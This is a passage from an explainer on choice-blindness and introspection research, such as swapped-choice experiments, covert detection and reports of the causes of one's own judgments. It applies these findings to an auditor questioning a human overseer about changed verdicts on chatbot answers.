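Suppose the overseer's September verdict was a misclick, and she comes up with the lenient reading only when the auditor asks her to explain the verdict. The psychologist Liane Young told Corbyn that people who are fooled into thinking they hold a view will find reasons for it themselves. Next week, the overseer may pass similar answers because of that lenient reading.

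How much this matters depends on how close the case was for her. If her willingness to pass such answers was 40 on a scale of 100, a shift of 20 points takes her to 60 and she now passes them, but if it was 10, she only reaches 30 and still fails them. The interview is therefore most likely to change her verdicts on close cases, which are also the ones an auditor is most likely to ask about.

It can also spoil the auditor's other evidence. If the interviewee grades new test cases after the interview, lenient grades may only reflect what she talked herself into, but the auditor would take them as confirmation of her explanation. This is a good reason to give her the test cases first.

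Asking people for reasons is less worrying when the recorded verdict is one they really meant. In both of the 2018 experiments, people who explained an unaltered answer rated the proposal afterwards much as they had before, and so did people who only acknowledged one. However, Strandberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who gave more arguments for a cause came to support it more strongly. Their own experiments tracked only people's ratings, and someone can become harder to argue out of a verdict without changing their rating. Asking for reasons may well entrench a genuine verdict, but the clearest evidence of change comes from people who were defending an answer they had never given.

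### Openness to other views

The researchers don't think these results reflect badly on their participants. Hall told Corbyn that the moral survey shows "how open and flexible people can actually be". The 2012 paper asks whether anyone should hold an extreme opinion about a conflict as complicated as the Israeli-Palestinian one. In the Swedish election study, voters often gave knowledgeable and coherent arguments for policies they had rejected a few minutes earlier. They seemed able to see the merits of the other side's policies as long as nobody told them which side had proposed them.

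In Scientific American's *How Political Opinions Change*, Philip Pärnamets, who worked on the 2018 experiments, and the psychologist Jay Van Bavel suggest that this might happen because people with nobody to argue against are free to consider the merits of the other position. They compare it to picking out red trousers for the evening. You defend your choice if your partner says you should have chosen the blue pair, but if your partner secretly swaps them, you may put the blue ones on and decide that they look rather good.

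This is a fair description of what people did, but it is an odd kind of openness. Most of them considered the other position only because they thought it was already theirs, which doesn't show that they would listen to an opponent who argued for it openly. Hall and colleagues admit they don't know how to get the same effect without deceiving people. The students who knowingly explained hypothetical answers are the best evidence that this can be done, though their subject was much less divisive than an election.

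Flexibility is welcome in a voter weighing up a policy, but it causes more trouble in an overseer whose verdicts the company uses to judge the chatbot. If her opinion moves towards whatever verdict the file records, asking her to review an old verdict is a poor way to find out whether the file is wrong.

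## Do people fail to notice the swap, or notice it and say nothing?

In most of these experiments, the researchers counted a swap as missed if the participant didn't object to it. But a voter might see a wrong mark on the form, suppose that she misread the question and say nothing to avoid a fuss. Psychologists use the term "covert detection" for noticing a swap without saying so at the time. Moore and Haggard raised the possibility in 2006, in *Commentary on 'How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know'*. It is hard to rule out because asking participants to report mismatches would give the trick away. If most of the silent participants had noticed, the experiments would tell us more about people's reluctance to object than about how well they know their own minds.

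The researchers at Lund have long argued that people noticing the swap and saying nothing can't explain much of the effect. Vogel (2024) sets out their case in a Lund doctoral thesis, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*. Many people who missed a swap later predicted that they would notice one. People who score high on questionnaires about compliance, or about wanting to make a good impression, seem no more likely to accept a swap. And people often come to prefer the option that the experimenter falsely presented as their choice, as though they believed it was theirs.

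These arguments have some force, but they aren't decisive. A compliance questionnaire measures a general habit of giving in, and someone without that habit may still assume an odd picture is part of the task. The change in preferences also leaves room for doubt, since the students in the experiment by Olson and colleagues moved towards answers they knew were hypothetical.

### Picking out the swaps afterwards

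Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, designed two experiments to detect people who notice the swap but say nothing. In the first, 41 people viewed 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and chose the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. After eight of these choices, the software displayed the rejected photograph for five seconds, and the participant then explained aloud why they had chosen it. At the end, the experimenters revealed the trick and gave participants an unexpected memory test, which asked them to identify the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30 in a new order.

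Participants objected to 56.4% of the swaps at the time, but later identified 84.5% of them on the sheet, including 83% (115 of 138) of those they had let pass. They wrongly picked only about 3% of the other pairs, so they weren't simply guessing. The gap was largest for the first swap, which 10 of the 41 participants objected to at the time and 31 identified later.

Eight people objected to every swap, 23 to some and ten to none. The ten who never objected identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps, about as many as everyone else. Grassi and colleagues conclude that up to 80% of their participants noticed at least some swaps without reporting them.

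The second experiment showed 23 new participants black-and-white photographs of women's faces, much like those in the original card trick. The participants objected to about 60% of the swaps. They later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not objected to (29.4%), which at first sight suggests that they had missed most of them.

But the memory test worked badly with faces. People could pick out only 53% of the swaps they had objected to aloud a few minutes earlier, so they probably also forgot some that they had noticed silently. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that they also identified 53% of the swaps they noticed silently, and 9% of the swaps they missed, which is how often they wrongly picked an unswapped pair. They identified 29% of all the swaps they let pass, so under these assumptions they would have noticed about 47% of them. The same calculation for the colour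 photographs gives 96%.

These figures depend on the assumptions. Objecting aloud probably helps people remember a swap, in which case they silently noticed more than 47%. But people may also work out afterwards that they must have seen the wrong face, in which case they noticed fewer.

Overall, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people silently noticed 65.5% of the swaps they let pass. But two thirds of those swaps came from the experiment with colour photographs, so the average is a poor guide to faces. They say their results "suggest no failure of detection" and cast doubt on choice blindness in general. That is fair for the photographs but goes too far for the faces, where people may have missed about half of the swaps they let pass. They also acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to sleight-of-hand experiments, in which people have better reason to think they have misremembered.

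### Remembering a choice without noticing the swap

A memory test given after the experimenters have revealed the trick has another problem. Someone who remembers choosing the lighthouse and then talking about the harbour can now deduce that there was a swap, even if nothing seemed wrong at the time.

Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, found that people can remember their original answer after missing a swap. They asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 women looked, on a scale from 1 to 10. The software moved three of the ratings by three points before participants were asked for written reasons. Participants objected to 40.5% of the altered ratings. The experimenters then told them that some ratings were false and asked them to recall the originals.

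People recalled the exact original for 52.3% of the altered ratings they had objected to and 42.7% of those they had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They gave the false rating as their own in fewer than 3% of cases. Sagana and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have rated the faces again instead of remembering their first rating. The altered ratings also shifted people's answers slightly in the false direction. But forgetting doesn't seem to be the main reason they let the false ratings pass, since many could give the original rating once somebody told them there was a reason to look for it.

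This weakens the memory test as evidence of covert detection, and Grassi and colleagues accept that later inference may have influenced it. But they also have evidence that avoids this problem. Before revealing anything about the colour photographs, they asked people whether they had noticed anything special about the experiment. Thirty of the 34 people with a recorded answer mentioned that the wrong pictures had appeared. Some had also said so during the session. At the sixth swap, one participant told the experimenter that they had had doubts earlier, but "this time I'm very sure".

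### What the pupils show

Grassi and colleagues also used an eye tracker to measure people's pupils, which widen when a person is surprised. They compared average pupil size two to four seconds after a photograph appeared, before the participant had started to explain the choice. In both experiments, pupils were wider after a swap than after an ordinary choice, whether or not the person went on to object.

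The swaps that people neither objected to nor identified afterwards are the hardest to interpret. With colour photographs, only 16 of these swaps had usable recordings, too few to show whether pupils had widened. With faces, pupils did widen. Perhaps people noticed these swaps and then forgot them, or a pupil can respond to a mismatch that the person isn't aware of.

The two sides have already disagreed about an earlier eye-tracking study by Pärnamets and colleagues. According to Grassi and colleagues, it also found that pupils widened after swaps people did not report, though less than after swaps they did report. Pärnamets and colleagues thought this might reflect mental effort without awareness. Vogel describes the same study as finding very little difference between unreported swaps and ordinary choices, and treats it as evidence against covert detection. Both descriptions could be accurate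 if the difference was small, but a small difference could arise because a few people were very surprised or because many were slightly unsettled.

Pupil size was also a poor guide to individual trials. Grassi and colleagues used it to sort swaps from ordinary choices, and were right 65.5% of the time with colour photographs and 60.8% with faces, compared with 51% and 54% for always guessing the more common kind of trial. When they tried to separate the swaps that people objected to from those they let pass, they did no better than chance. This could mean that people had noticed both kinds, or just that the measure was weak. An auditor could not use an eye tracker to tell whether a particular overseer had noticed a particular false record.

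### Why people kept quiet

After the experiment with colour photographs, the researchers asked people why they had said nothing about the swaps. Thirteen of those who had objected to some swaps but not others answered, and they could give more than one reason. Eleven thought they had pressed the wrong key, and seven had suspected a fault in the experiment. Nine of the ten who never objected had assumed that the false pictures were part of the experiment.

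Eight of those ten also said they had given reasons for choosing the false picture. They knowingly justified a choice they had not made because they thought that was the task. One person reacted to the first two swaps with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that", but explained the pictures anyway. This is not confabulation as Bortolotti defines it, since these people knew what they had chosen. Some of the explanations that earlier researchers collected after swaps may therefore have come from people who were playing along.

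This evidence consists of people explaining their own past behaviour, which is the kind of report that choice blindness is supposed to make us doubt. It is also more comfortable to say "I thought it was part of the experiment" than "I didn't notice". But people were accurate about what they had done. On average, their estimates of how many times they had objected were within about a quarter of an objection of the true number. It is harder to check whether they were equally accurate about why they had kept quiet.

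### When people know that errors are likely

People who have been asked to look for swaps have little reason to keep quiet about one. In an experiment that Vogel summarises, 200 people chose between faces online, and the software swapped eight of each person's choices. Half of them knew in advance that there would be swaps and had been asked to catch them. This half did not reject 24% of the swaps, compared with 58% for the others.

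Politeness can't easily explain that 24%. If a warning only makes people more attentive, people who weren't warned must have failed to notice at least as many swaps. That would be at least 24 of every 58 swaps they let pass, or about 41%. The other 34 could be swaps they noticed but didn't mention, or swaps they would have caught if they had paid more attention. This estimate is for different people and a different task, but it fits reasonably well with the rough correction for faces in the experiment by Grassi and colleagues. Both suggest that some silent participants missed the swap and others noticed it but said nothing.

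Among people who had not been warned, those whose first swap came later in the session were less likely to reject it. Vogel suggests that they had learned to trust what the software displayed. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of trust more directly by making the experimenters look unreliable.

In their first experiment, 77 students chose between pairs of faces on a computer and gave a reason by clicking a button such as "Eyes" or "Nose". One of the buttons was "I chose the other card". For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error interrupted the session after the first swap, and an actor posing as a researcher came to fix it. He was confident and capable with one group, and admitted to the other that he didn't really know how to deal with such errors. The third group had no interruption.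 The table gives the percentage of students who reported each swap.

| | Before the error | First swap after it | Second swap after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent researcher | 11% | 44% | 30% |
| Competent researcher | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| No error | 13% | 13% | 29% |

In a second experiment, the same actor pretended to be another participant in the waiting room and either praised or criticized the laboratory. Of the 20 students who heard that the researchers were unreliable, 25% reported the first swap, compared with none of the 21 who heard that they were good. By the third swap, the two groups were about equal. In a third experiment with 442 people online, a welcome message that made the researchers sound inexperienced also raised reporting of the first swap, but not of later ones.

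Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap gives people a vague sense that something is wrong, which they report only if it is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends partly on how likely they think a mistake is. In the second and third experiments, people who expected the experimenter to be incompetent were also slightly more likely to report swaps that had not happened (2.9% against 0.4% of ordinary trials, and 3.9% against 2.4%). This fits the idea that they needed less evidence before blaming the experimenter.

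It is still unclear whether the incompetent researcher helped people notice swaps or only made them more willing to mention those they had noticed. Marchant and colleagues lean towards the view that people's expectations changed, but can't rule out that complaining felt less awkward. Either way, trust in the source of the record matters. An overseer usually has good reason to trust her company's files more than her own memory of one answer among hundreds, and an auditor who presents the file as settled fact gives her another reason not to question it.

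### Confidence and weak decisions

In both experiments by Grassi and colleagues, people objected more often when they had been confident in their choice. Confidence had a smaller effect, or no detectable effect, on whether they later identified the swap. The researchers infer that people also noticed swaps of choices they were unsure about, but had less reason to insist on their original choice. "It was a 50:50 decision," said one participant, who later identified the swap correctly.

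People also catch more swaps when they are familiar with the options. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children chose between chocolate brands they knew and caught about 85% of the swaps. The researchers themselves tried to make people care more by offering a better chance in a raffle for 50-euro vouchers, but this made no measurable difference.

Recording how sure an overseer is when she gives her verdict might help an auditor judge how likely she is to challenge a false record of it. How sure she sounds later, after seeing the record, may be much less useful. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider studied this using scalp electrodes in *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* (2021). Thirty people looked at a face and a spiral laid over each other and chose which one to concentrate on. A computer used their brain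 signals to work out which they had chosen, then displayed it, but in a quarter of the trials it deliberately displayed the other one. Participants knew that this could happen. They then reported which one they had been concentrating on and how confident they were.

Participants' reports matched the computer's reading of their brain signals 71% of the time after true feedback, compared with 57% after false feedback. After true feedback, 80% of confident reports matched, compared with 58% of unconfident ones. After false feedback, confident reports matched less often than unconfident ones, at 46% compared with 66%. When people confidently agreed with false feedback, the brain signals for their original choice had tended to be weak and variable. Rebouillat and colleagues think people combine what they know of their own decision with the feedback, and rely more on the feedback when the decision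 was weak.

However, the computer was right in only 78% of training trials, where the researchers knew what people were looking at. If someone was concentrating on a face but the computer decoded a spiral, a trial meant to mislead them would display the face, which was the true answer. A person who confidently agreed would be right, but the researchers would count the report as a confident error. Such mistakes could produce at least part of the reversal. Rebouillat and colleagues found no sign that weak signals went with decoding errors in practice trials, and their results held when they removed trials in which people might have switched at the last moment. These checks make the finding more credible but don't rule out the problem. The task also differs from an interview, because nobody had to give reasons for concentrating on a spiral.

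### Was the choice mistaken or changed?

Even when people really don't notice a swap, it isn't obvious what they are wrong about. In *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019) give the example of Helena, who chooses a blue dress over a grey one because it is brighter. The shop assistant packs the grey dress by mistake. At home, Helena finds it in the bag, assumes she chose it and tells her flatmate that it is more elegant.

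On the usual interpretation, which they call choice error, Helena still prefers the blue dress. She is wrong about which dress she chose and which she likes better. On the alternative, choice change, believing that she chose the grey dress has led her to prefer it. She is right about what she wants now, and her talk of elegance describes a real preference. She doesn't know that her choice has changed, or that a mistake in the shop changed it.

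Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett argue that choice change is the better interpretation of at least some experiments, especially those on moral and political views. On this interpretation, Helena would take the grey dress if she were back in the shop, and they cite an experiment in which people did choose differently the second time. In the online experiment with faces, people who had missed a swap were also more likely to choose the swapped-in face later. But people make the second choice after accepting the false record, and often after defending it, so it can't show whether they already preferred the new option when they began to explain it or came to prefer it by explaining it.

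The distinction matters for claims about self-ignorance. Choice error means that people can be wrong about their own present preferences, a serious failure of self-knowledge. With choice change, people still know what they prefer now, but their preferences look fickle. A person who notices the swap and plays along knows both what they chose and what they prefer. Grassi and colleagues add that some people may see that the picture is the wrong one but knowingly change their minds because they find it just as good.

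Suppose the overseer failed the painkiller answer in September, but the file says she passed it, and she tells the auditor that the rule bans only advice fitted to a particular patient. If this is choice error, she still thinks the answer is unacceptable and will probably fail the next one like it. If it is choice change, she now believes what she is telling the auditor and will probably pass the next one. If she has noticed the mistake, she knows she failed the answer and is defending the recorded pass because she assumes the auditor wants her to.

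### The same answer from both

An interviewer can learn more from someone who noticed and complied than from someone who noticed nothing. Suppose again that a software fault has reversed the overseer's March verdict. If she remembers passing the answer in March but assumes she must have clicked the wrong button, she has the information the auditor needs. The auditor might bring it out just by asking whether the record looks right before asking about reasons. If she has noticed nothing, that question may prompt her to remember, as it did for many of the people who recalled their original ratings. If it doesn't, the auditor will have to find the fault in the system's logs.

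If the auditor asks only why she changed her mind, she is likely to give the same misleading explanation whether or not she has noticed the mistake.

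## How well do people know what caused their judgments?

Outside a swap experiment, people who explain a judgment are usually explaining one they really made. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson set out evidence for doubting that people can tell by introspection what caused such judgments, and psychologists have argued about the question since.

### Stockings and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers, in what was presented as a consumer survey, which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice. When interviewers asked directly whether position might have affected them, nearly all denied it.

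In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". One pair was "ocean-moon", which the researchers hoped would make people think of Tide. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide is the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

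Some of those students may have been right. If 20 students in 100 say "Tide" after learning the pair and 10 would have said it anyway, then about half of the 20 answered that way for another reason, possibly because their mother used Tide, but nobody can tell which half. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. But these reports matched the actual effects poorly. For some target words, nobody reported an influence, and for one, more than twice as many people reported an influence as the pair could have affected.

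People can also believe that something influenced their judgment when it had no effect. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the scene without the description predicted that it would have increased the impact for them too.

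Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked what caused a judgment usually work out what would plausibly cause it, using theories they share with the people around them, rather than remembering the actual cause. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may simply have considered why people enjoy parties, then checked that no one he strongly disliked had been there.

On this account, people will often be right about what caused their judgments, because shared theories are often right. They should do best when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and when their training tells them what ought to count. Nisbett and Wilson expected university admissions officers to be reasonably accurate about how they weigh an application. They expected people to become less accurate as time passes, and to overlook the surroundings, the order in which they saw things, and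 anything that did not happen. Overlooking what did not happen is a problem for the auditor, because if the assistant's summary swayed the overseer by leaving out that the user drank heavily, she never saw the cause.

They acknowledged choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. They were also poor at guessing which influences would work, and did no better than their participants. They accepted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

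### The observer baseline

An accurate explanation of one's own judgment doesn't by itself show introspective access, because an outsider might have guessed the same cause. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed comparing people's reports with an observer baseline, which is how accurately an outsider with the same visible information can identify the cause. Only accuracy above that baseline counts as evidence of introspective access.

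Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran an experiment to test how well people know what caused their judgments. Women read a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant had an excellent academic record, whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet the applicant. Readers rated the applicant's intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility, and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file estimated the effects from one-line descriptions of the details.

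For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, and the observers' estimates correlated 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations were -0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers were about as inaccurate. In both cases, the readers' reports closely matched the estimates of the observers, who had never opened the file.

How often people's reports are correct doesn't determine how far they beat the baseline. Suppose the true causes of 100 changed verdicts are known. If overseers name 70 of them correctly and colleagues who have seen only the files name 68, the overseers' reports are mostly true, but an auditor could learn nearly as much from the colleagues. If overseers name 40 and colleagues name 15, most of the overseers' reports are wrong, but they still contain information that the colleagues couldn't provide.

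The experiment with the job applicant was a weak test of this kind of knowledge. Each correlation compares only five details, so one unusual detail could change it a lot. The correlations also use averages across readers. If one reader is charmed by clumsiness and another can't stand it, each may know this about herself, but the average hides it, and an observer only has to guess how readers respond overall. In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller (1978) objected that the original statistical tests were inappropriate, reanalysed the data, and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their mental processes.

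When participants and observers agree, both may be guessing from the same theory, or participants may know the cause and observers may guess it correctly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' Access to Cognitive Processes*, argued that agreement is therefore confounded as evidence that people lack access to their cognitive processes. They also thought that cues about what the experimenters expected could explain much of the original data. Later experiments, which Newell and Shanks cite in a review discussed below, found that people predict the influences on their own judgments better than observers can.

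### Could anyone have named position as the cause?

Smith and Miller also questioned what the stockings study had to do with self-knowledge. Newell and Shanks (2014) develop this argument in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. Shoppers usually looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. If they preferred each new pair to the last as long as it seemed no worse, they would end up choosing the pair on the far right, because the pairs were identical. Position would have affected only the order of their comparisons, which were about quality. The shoppers would then have been correct to say that they chose on quality and that position had nothing to do with it. Newell and Shanks compare them to a woman who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her.

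This can't be quite what happened, because some shoppers chose the pair on the far left, and the rule would never lead them to choose it unless they saw differences between the pairs. But a looser version of the rule would produce the same tendency to choose pairs on the right.

If the shoppers followed a rule of this kind, it is puzzling that none of them mentioned it. One possible explanation, from a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review, is that the task practically invited confabulation. The stockings were identical, so there was no good reason to choose one pair over another, and any reason the shoppers gave about the stockings was bound to be wrong. Judging introspection by such cases would be like judging colour vision in the dark, because people may know their reasons perfectly well when they have some.

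That is a fair defence of ordinary self-knowledge, but it is less reassuring for an auditor. Verdicts are most likely to change on close cases, and the commentary's "degraded conditions" also include hard cases.

Newell and Shanks distinguish proximal causes, which are what a person is thinking at the moment of choice, from distal causes, which produced those thoughts. Suppose you order spinach because you believe it is healthy, and you believe this because your mother told you so as a child. Even if you have forgotten her advice, you can still explain your order correctly. Sandis argued similarly about Professor Moody. The auditor faces the same difficulty, because the overseer may correctly name her lenient reading, the proximal cause, without knowing about the slanted summaries, the distal cause.

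A related dispute concerns what counts as a mental process. Nisbett and Wilson asked an acquaintance how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They replied that this was only an intermediate result, since he couldn't say how he had remembered his uncle's name. One can make the same reply to any step a person reports. Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes people supposedly can't report, and that their claim, as stated, was impossible to refute.

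*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on different grounds to how people have used the stockings study. It argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. A shopper might then introspect well on comparing two pairs without knowing what caused them to prefer one. This may be right about introspection, but an interview about a changed verdict is largely about what caused the change.

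### Better tests of awareness

Newell and Shanks also set out four criteria for deciding whether someone is unaware of an influence. The questions should be reliable, so that embarrassment or a wish to please doesn't affect the answers. They should be relevant, asking about what drove the decision. They should be immediate, because people forget, and sensitive, giving people the same cues they had when they decided. An auditor who questions an overseer in an office about a verdict from months ago, with the overseer's competence in question, would struggle to meet any of these criteria.

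Weak questioning may explain some well-known findings that experts misjudge how they make decisions. In one study that Newell and Shanks describe, 13 stockbrokers rated how much they had relied on each of eight facts about a stock. Their ratings correlated only 0.34 with the weights that researchers inferred from their decisions. Experts in such studies tend to overstate their use of minor factors and understate their use of major ones. But they typically give these ratings once, after a long series of decisions, and they may confuse a factor's general importance with how much they used it. A doctor may also treat excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs, using whichever is available. She would rate both as very important, though a statistical analysis would show only moderate reliance on each.

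People described their judgments more accurately when asked sooner. Lagnado and colleagues had people predict an outcome from several cues and rate after each prediction how much they had relied on each cue. These ratings correlated strongly with the weights inferred from their predictions. In a later experiment, Speekenbrink and Shanks changed how useful the cues were during the task. People adapted and accurately reported how their reliance on the cues had changed. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the overseer's situation because it concerns a change in how people judge. But the participants reported the change while it was happening, whereas the overseer has to reconstruct hers from memory.

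People may also recognise their own policies for longer than the usual rating exercises suggest. Ten months after doctors had made a set of prescribing decisions, Harries and colleagues asked them to pick out a chart of their own policy from 12 charts. Each doctor could choose three, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the charts showed the weights inferred from their decisions, the doctors succeeded 48% of the time, as we would expect if about three in ten recognised their own policy and the rest guessed.

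Newell and Shanks conclude that the decision-making research they review contains little convincing evidence of unconscious influences. Other psychologists think this conclusion goes too far. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence, but say the review understates how much evidence there is. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) warn readers not to conclude that unconscious influences don't exist.

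### Choosing homes and films

The most thorough recent test is by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. It includes five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In three of them, participants made 100 choices, each between two options, and then reported how they had chosen. The options were imaginary rental homes in two of these studies and real films in the third. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, so that they would read the table. Those choosing films later had to watch the trailer for one of their choices.

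The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how heavily that person had weighted each attribute. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. If one home scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, its total value is (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 0.2), or about 0.72. A smaller home with a perfect kitchen might score 0.4 and 1.0, for a total of 0.50, so the person should choose the first home. A computer worked backward from the choices, searching for the weights that best accounted for all 100 of them.

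It also allowed for shortcuts, such as looking at only one attribute, counting several attributes equally, or noting which home is better on each attribute without considering by how much. Earlier research had usually assumed that everyone fully weighs all the attributes, but only 40% of these participants did. In those earlier studies, someone who truthfully reported a shortcut could therefore have seemed not to know how they made their judgments.

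Participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and reported whether they had used each shortcut. The table compares their answers with the estimates. Its first two rows give correlations between reported and estimated weights, calculated for each person and then averaged.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
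| Without those who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations remain high without these people (second row). The correlations also remain high after removing attributes that people said they had ignored, so participants weren't accurate merely because they knew which attributes they had ignored.

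These results surprised experts. Morris and colleagues described the experiments with homes to 147 people in decision research, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction, made by only three of them, was 0.80. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average of 0.32. The experts' prediction for the last row of the table, 36%, was much closer. Participants knew a good deal about their methods, since guessing would have produced about 17%, but more than half still got at least one part wrong.

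The remaining two studies compared participants with observers, using a much more demanding observer baseline than Nisbett and Bellows had. Each observer saw all the choices of one earlier participant and earned a bonus for accurately reporting that person's weights and method. The original participants had received no such bonus. The observers' average correlation was still lower than the participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, at about 0.63 and 0.32 respectively. The participants were also more likely than observers to identify the whole method correctly.

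Participants may have had an advantage other than introspection. Someone who has always hated small flats can report giving size a high weight without remembering the experiment. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the participant demographically. If overseers can report their own weights better than a well-informed outsider can, it is useful for an auditor to ask them, wherever the knowledge comes from.

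Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, so it would be useful to know which overseers to believe. But none of the researchers' measures reliably predicted accuracy. These included a reasoning test, an attention test and questionnaires about how much people reflect on themselves. People who think they know their own minds well aren't necessarily more accurate.

### Influences that nobody listed

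The 1977 and 2025 findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of influence. Size and traffic are reasons for choosing a home, and participants studied them in a table before every choice. The shoppers had no cause to think about the position of the stockings, which is no reason to prefer one pair over another. Morris and colleagues also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to report on it. They acknowledge that people may be less aware of attributes that are presented less explicitly.

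Participants then rated the same nine attributes that the computer had used. Suppose a participant also slightly preferred whichever home appeared on the left. That preference might have settled many of their close choices, but it was neither among the attributes they rated nor in the model of their choices. The weights they reported could match the estimated weights almost perfectly while the preference went unnoticed. Accurate reports about the listed attributes therefore don't show that people can identify influences that weren't listed.

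People may not recognize an influence even when it is listed among the possible causes. Nisbett and Wilson's interviewers asked shoppers whether position had affected their choice, and the shoppers denied it. Asking people directly about the word pairs drew more admissions of influence, but those admissions did not match who had been influenced.

The overseer can therefore probably tell the auditor how much weight she now gives to whether an answer is tailored to a particular patient, and perhaps to whether the dose is printed on the packet. She is much less likely to mention the order in which she saw the cases, or a detail missing from a summary. Even if she reported her weights accurately, they wouldn't explain the change. The model assumed that each person's weights stayed the same throughout the 100 choices, but the auditor wants to know why the overseer's changed between March and September.

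### Magistrates and burglars

An overseer applying company rules has more in common with a magistrate than with someone picking a film. English magistrates decide whether to release defendants until their next hearing, with or without conditions, or keep them in custody. The law sets out what they should consider. In a doctoral thesis, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) studied how they actually decide. Dhami and the thesis supervisor, the psychologist Peter Ayton, also published a journal article under the same title (Dhami and Ayton, 2001).

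In the first of the thesis's three studies, 81 magistrates decided 27 invented cases. Each case gave nine facts, including the offence, the defendant's age, sex and race, any previous convictions and the prosecution's request. Dhami compared several rules to see which best reproduced each magistrate's decisions. Two combined all nine facts. A third, the "matching heuristic", went through the facts in order of importance and stopped as soon as one pointed to conditions or custody. If none of the facts it checked did, it predicted unconditional release.

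The matching heuristic reproduced the decisions better than the other two rules. For 75% of magistrates, its best version checked only one fact. For one magistrate, that fact was how serious the offence was. In one case, the defendant was 18 and had a good bail record, strong ties to the community and no previous convictions, but faced a fairly serious charge. The rules that combined all nine facts predicted unconditional release, while the single-fact rule correctly predicted that this magistrate would be stricter.

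Some of the facts that fitted the decisions were not ones that the law tells magistrates to consider, and Dhami found that magistrates did not report these "extra-legal" facts as influential. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, found a similar pattern in real decisions by two courts. A simple rule again predicted the decisions better than a more complex one. The simple rule relied on earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and previous magistrates, which Dhami calls "passing the buck". Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases.

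But a rule that predicts decisions need not describe how people make them. A magistrate who says "I considered everything" might be telling the truth, having read all nine facts carefully but given the offence so much weight that the others almost never changed the outcome. Dhami also treated release on conditions and custody as the same outcome, which could hide facts that mattered only to the choice between them. And magistrates know they aren't supposed to decide by a defendant's sex or race, so some may have been aware of such an influence and not admitted it. An overseer who has been copying her assistant's suggestions has the same motive to keep quiet.

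The magistrates' confidence did not correlate with their consistency. Seven of the cases appeared twice, with only the name changed, according to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*. Only 29 of the 81 magistrates made the same decision both times in all seven, but we would expect about that many if every magistrate had repeated each decision 86% of the time. Their average confidence was 8.3 out of 10.

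Burglars seem to have understood their own judgments rather better. In *Simply criminal*, researchers asked burglars to judge whether homes were occupied and fitted the same kind of simple rule to their answers. The most important clue in these rules was whether there was a vehicle at the house, and most burglars correctly named the main clue in their own rule. A vehicle is easy to see and a sensible clue to use, and no law required the burglars to say they had considered something else.

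### Keeping a verdict after the reasons fail

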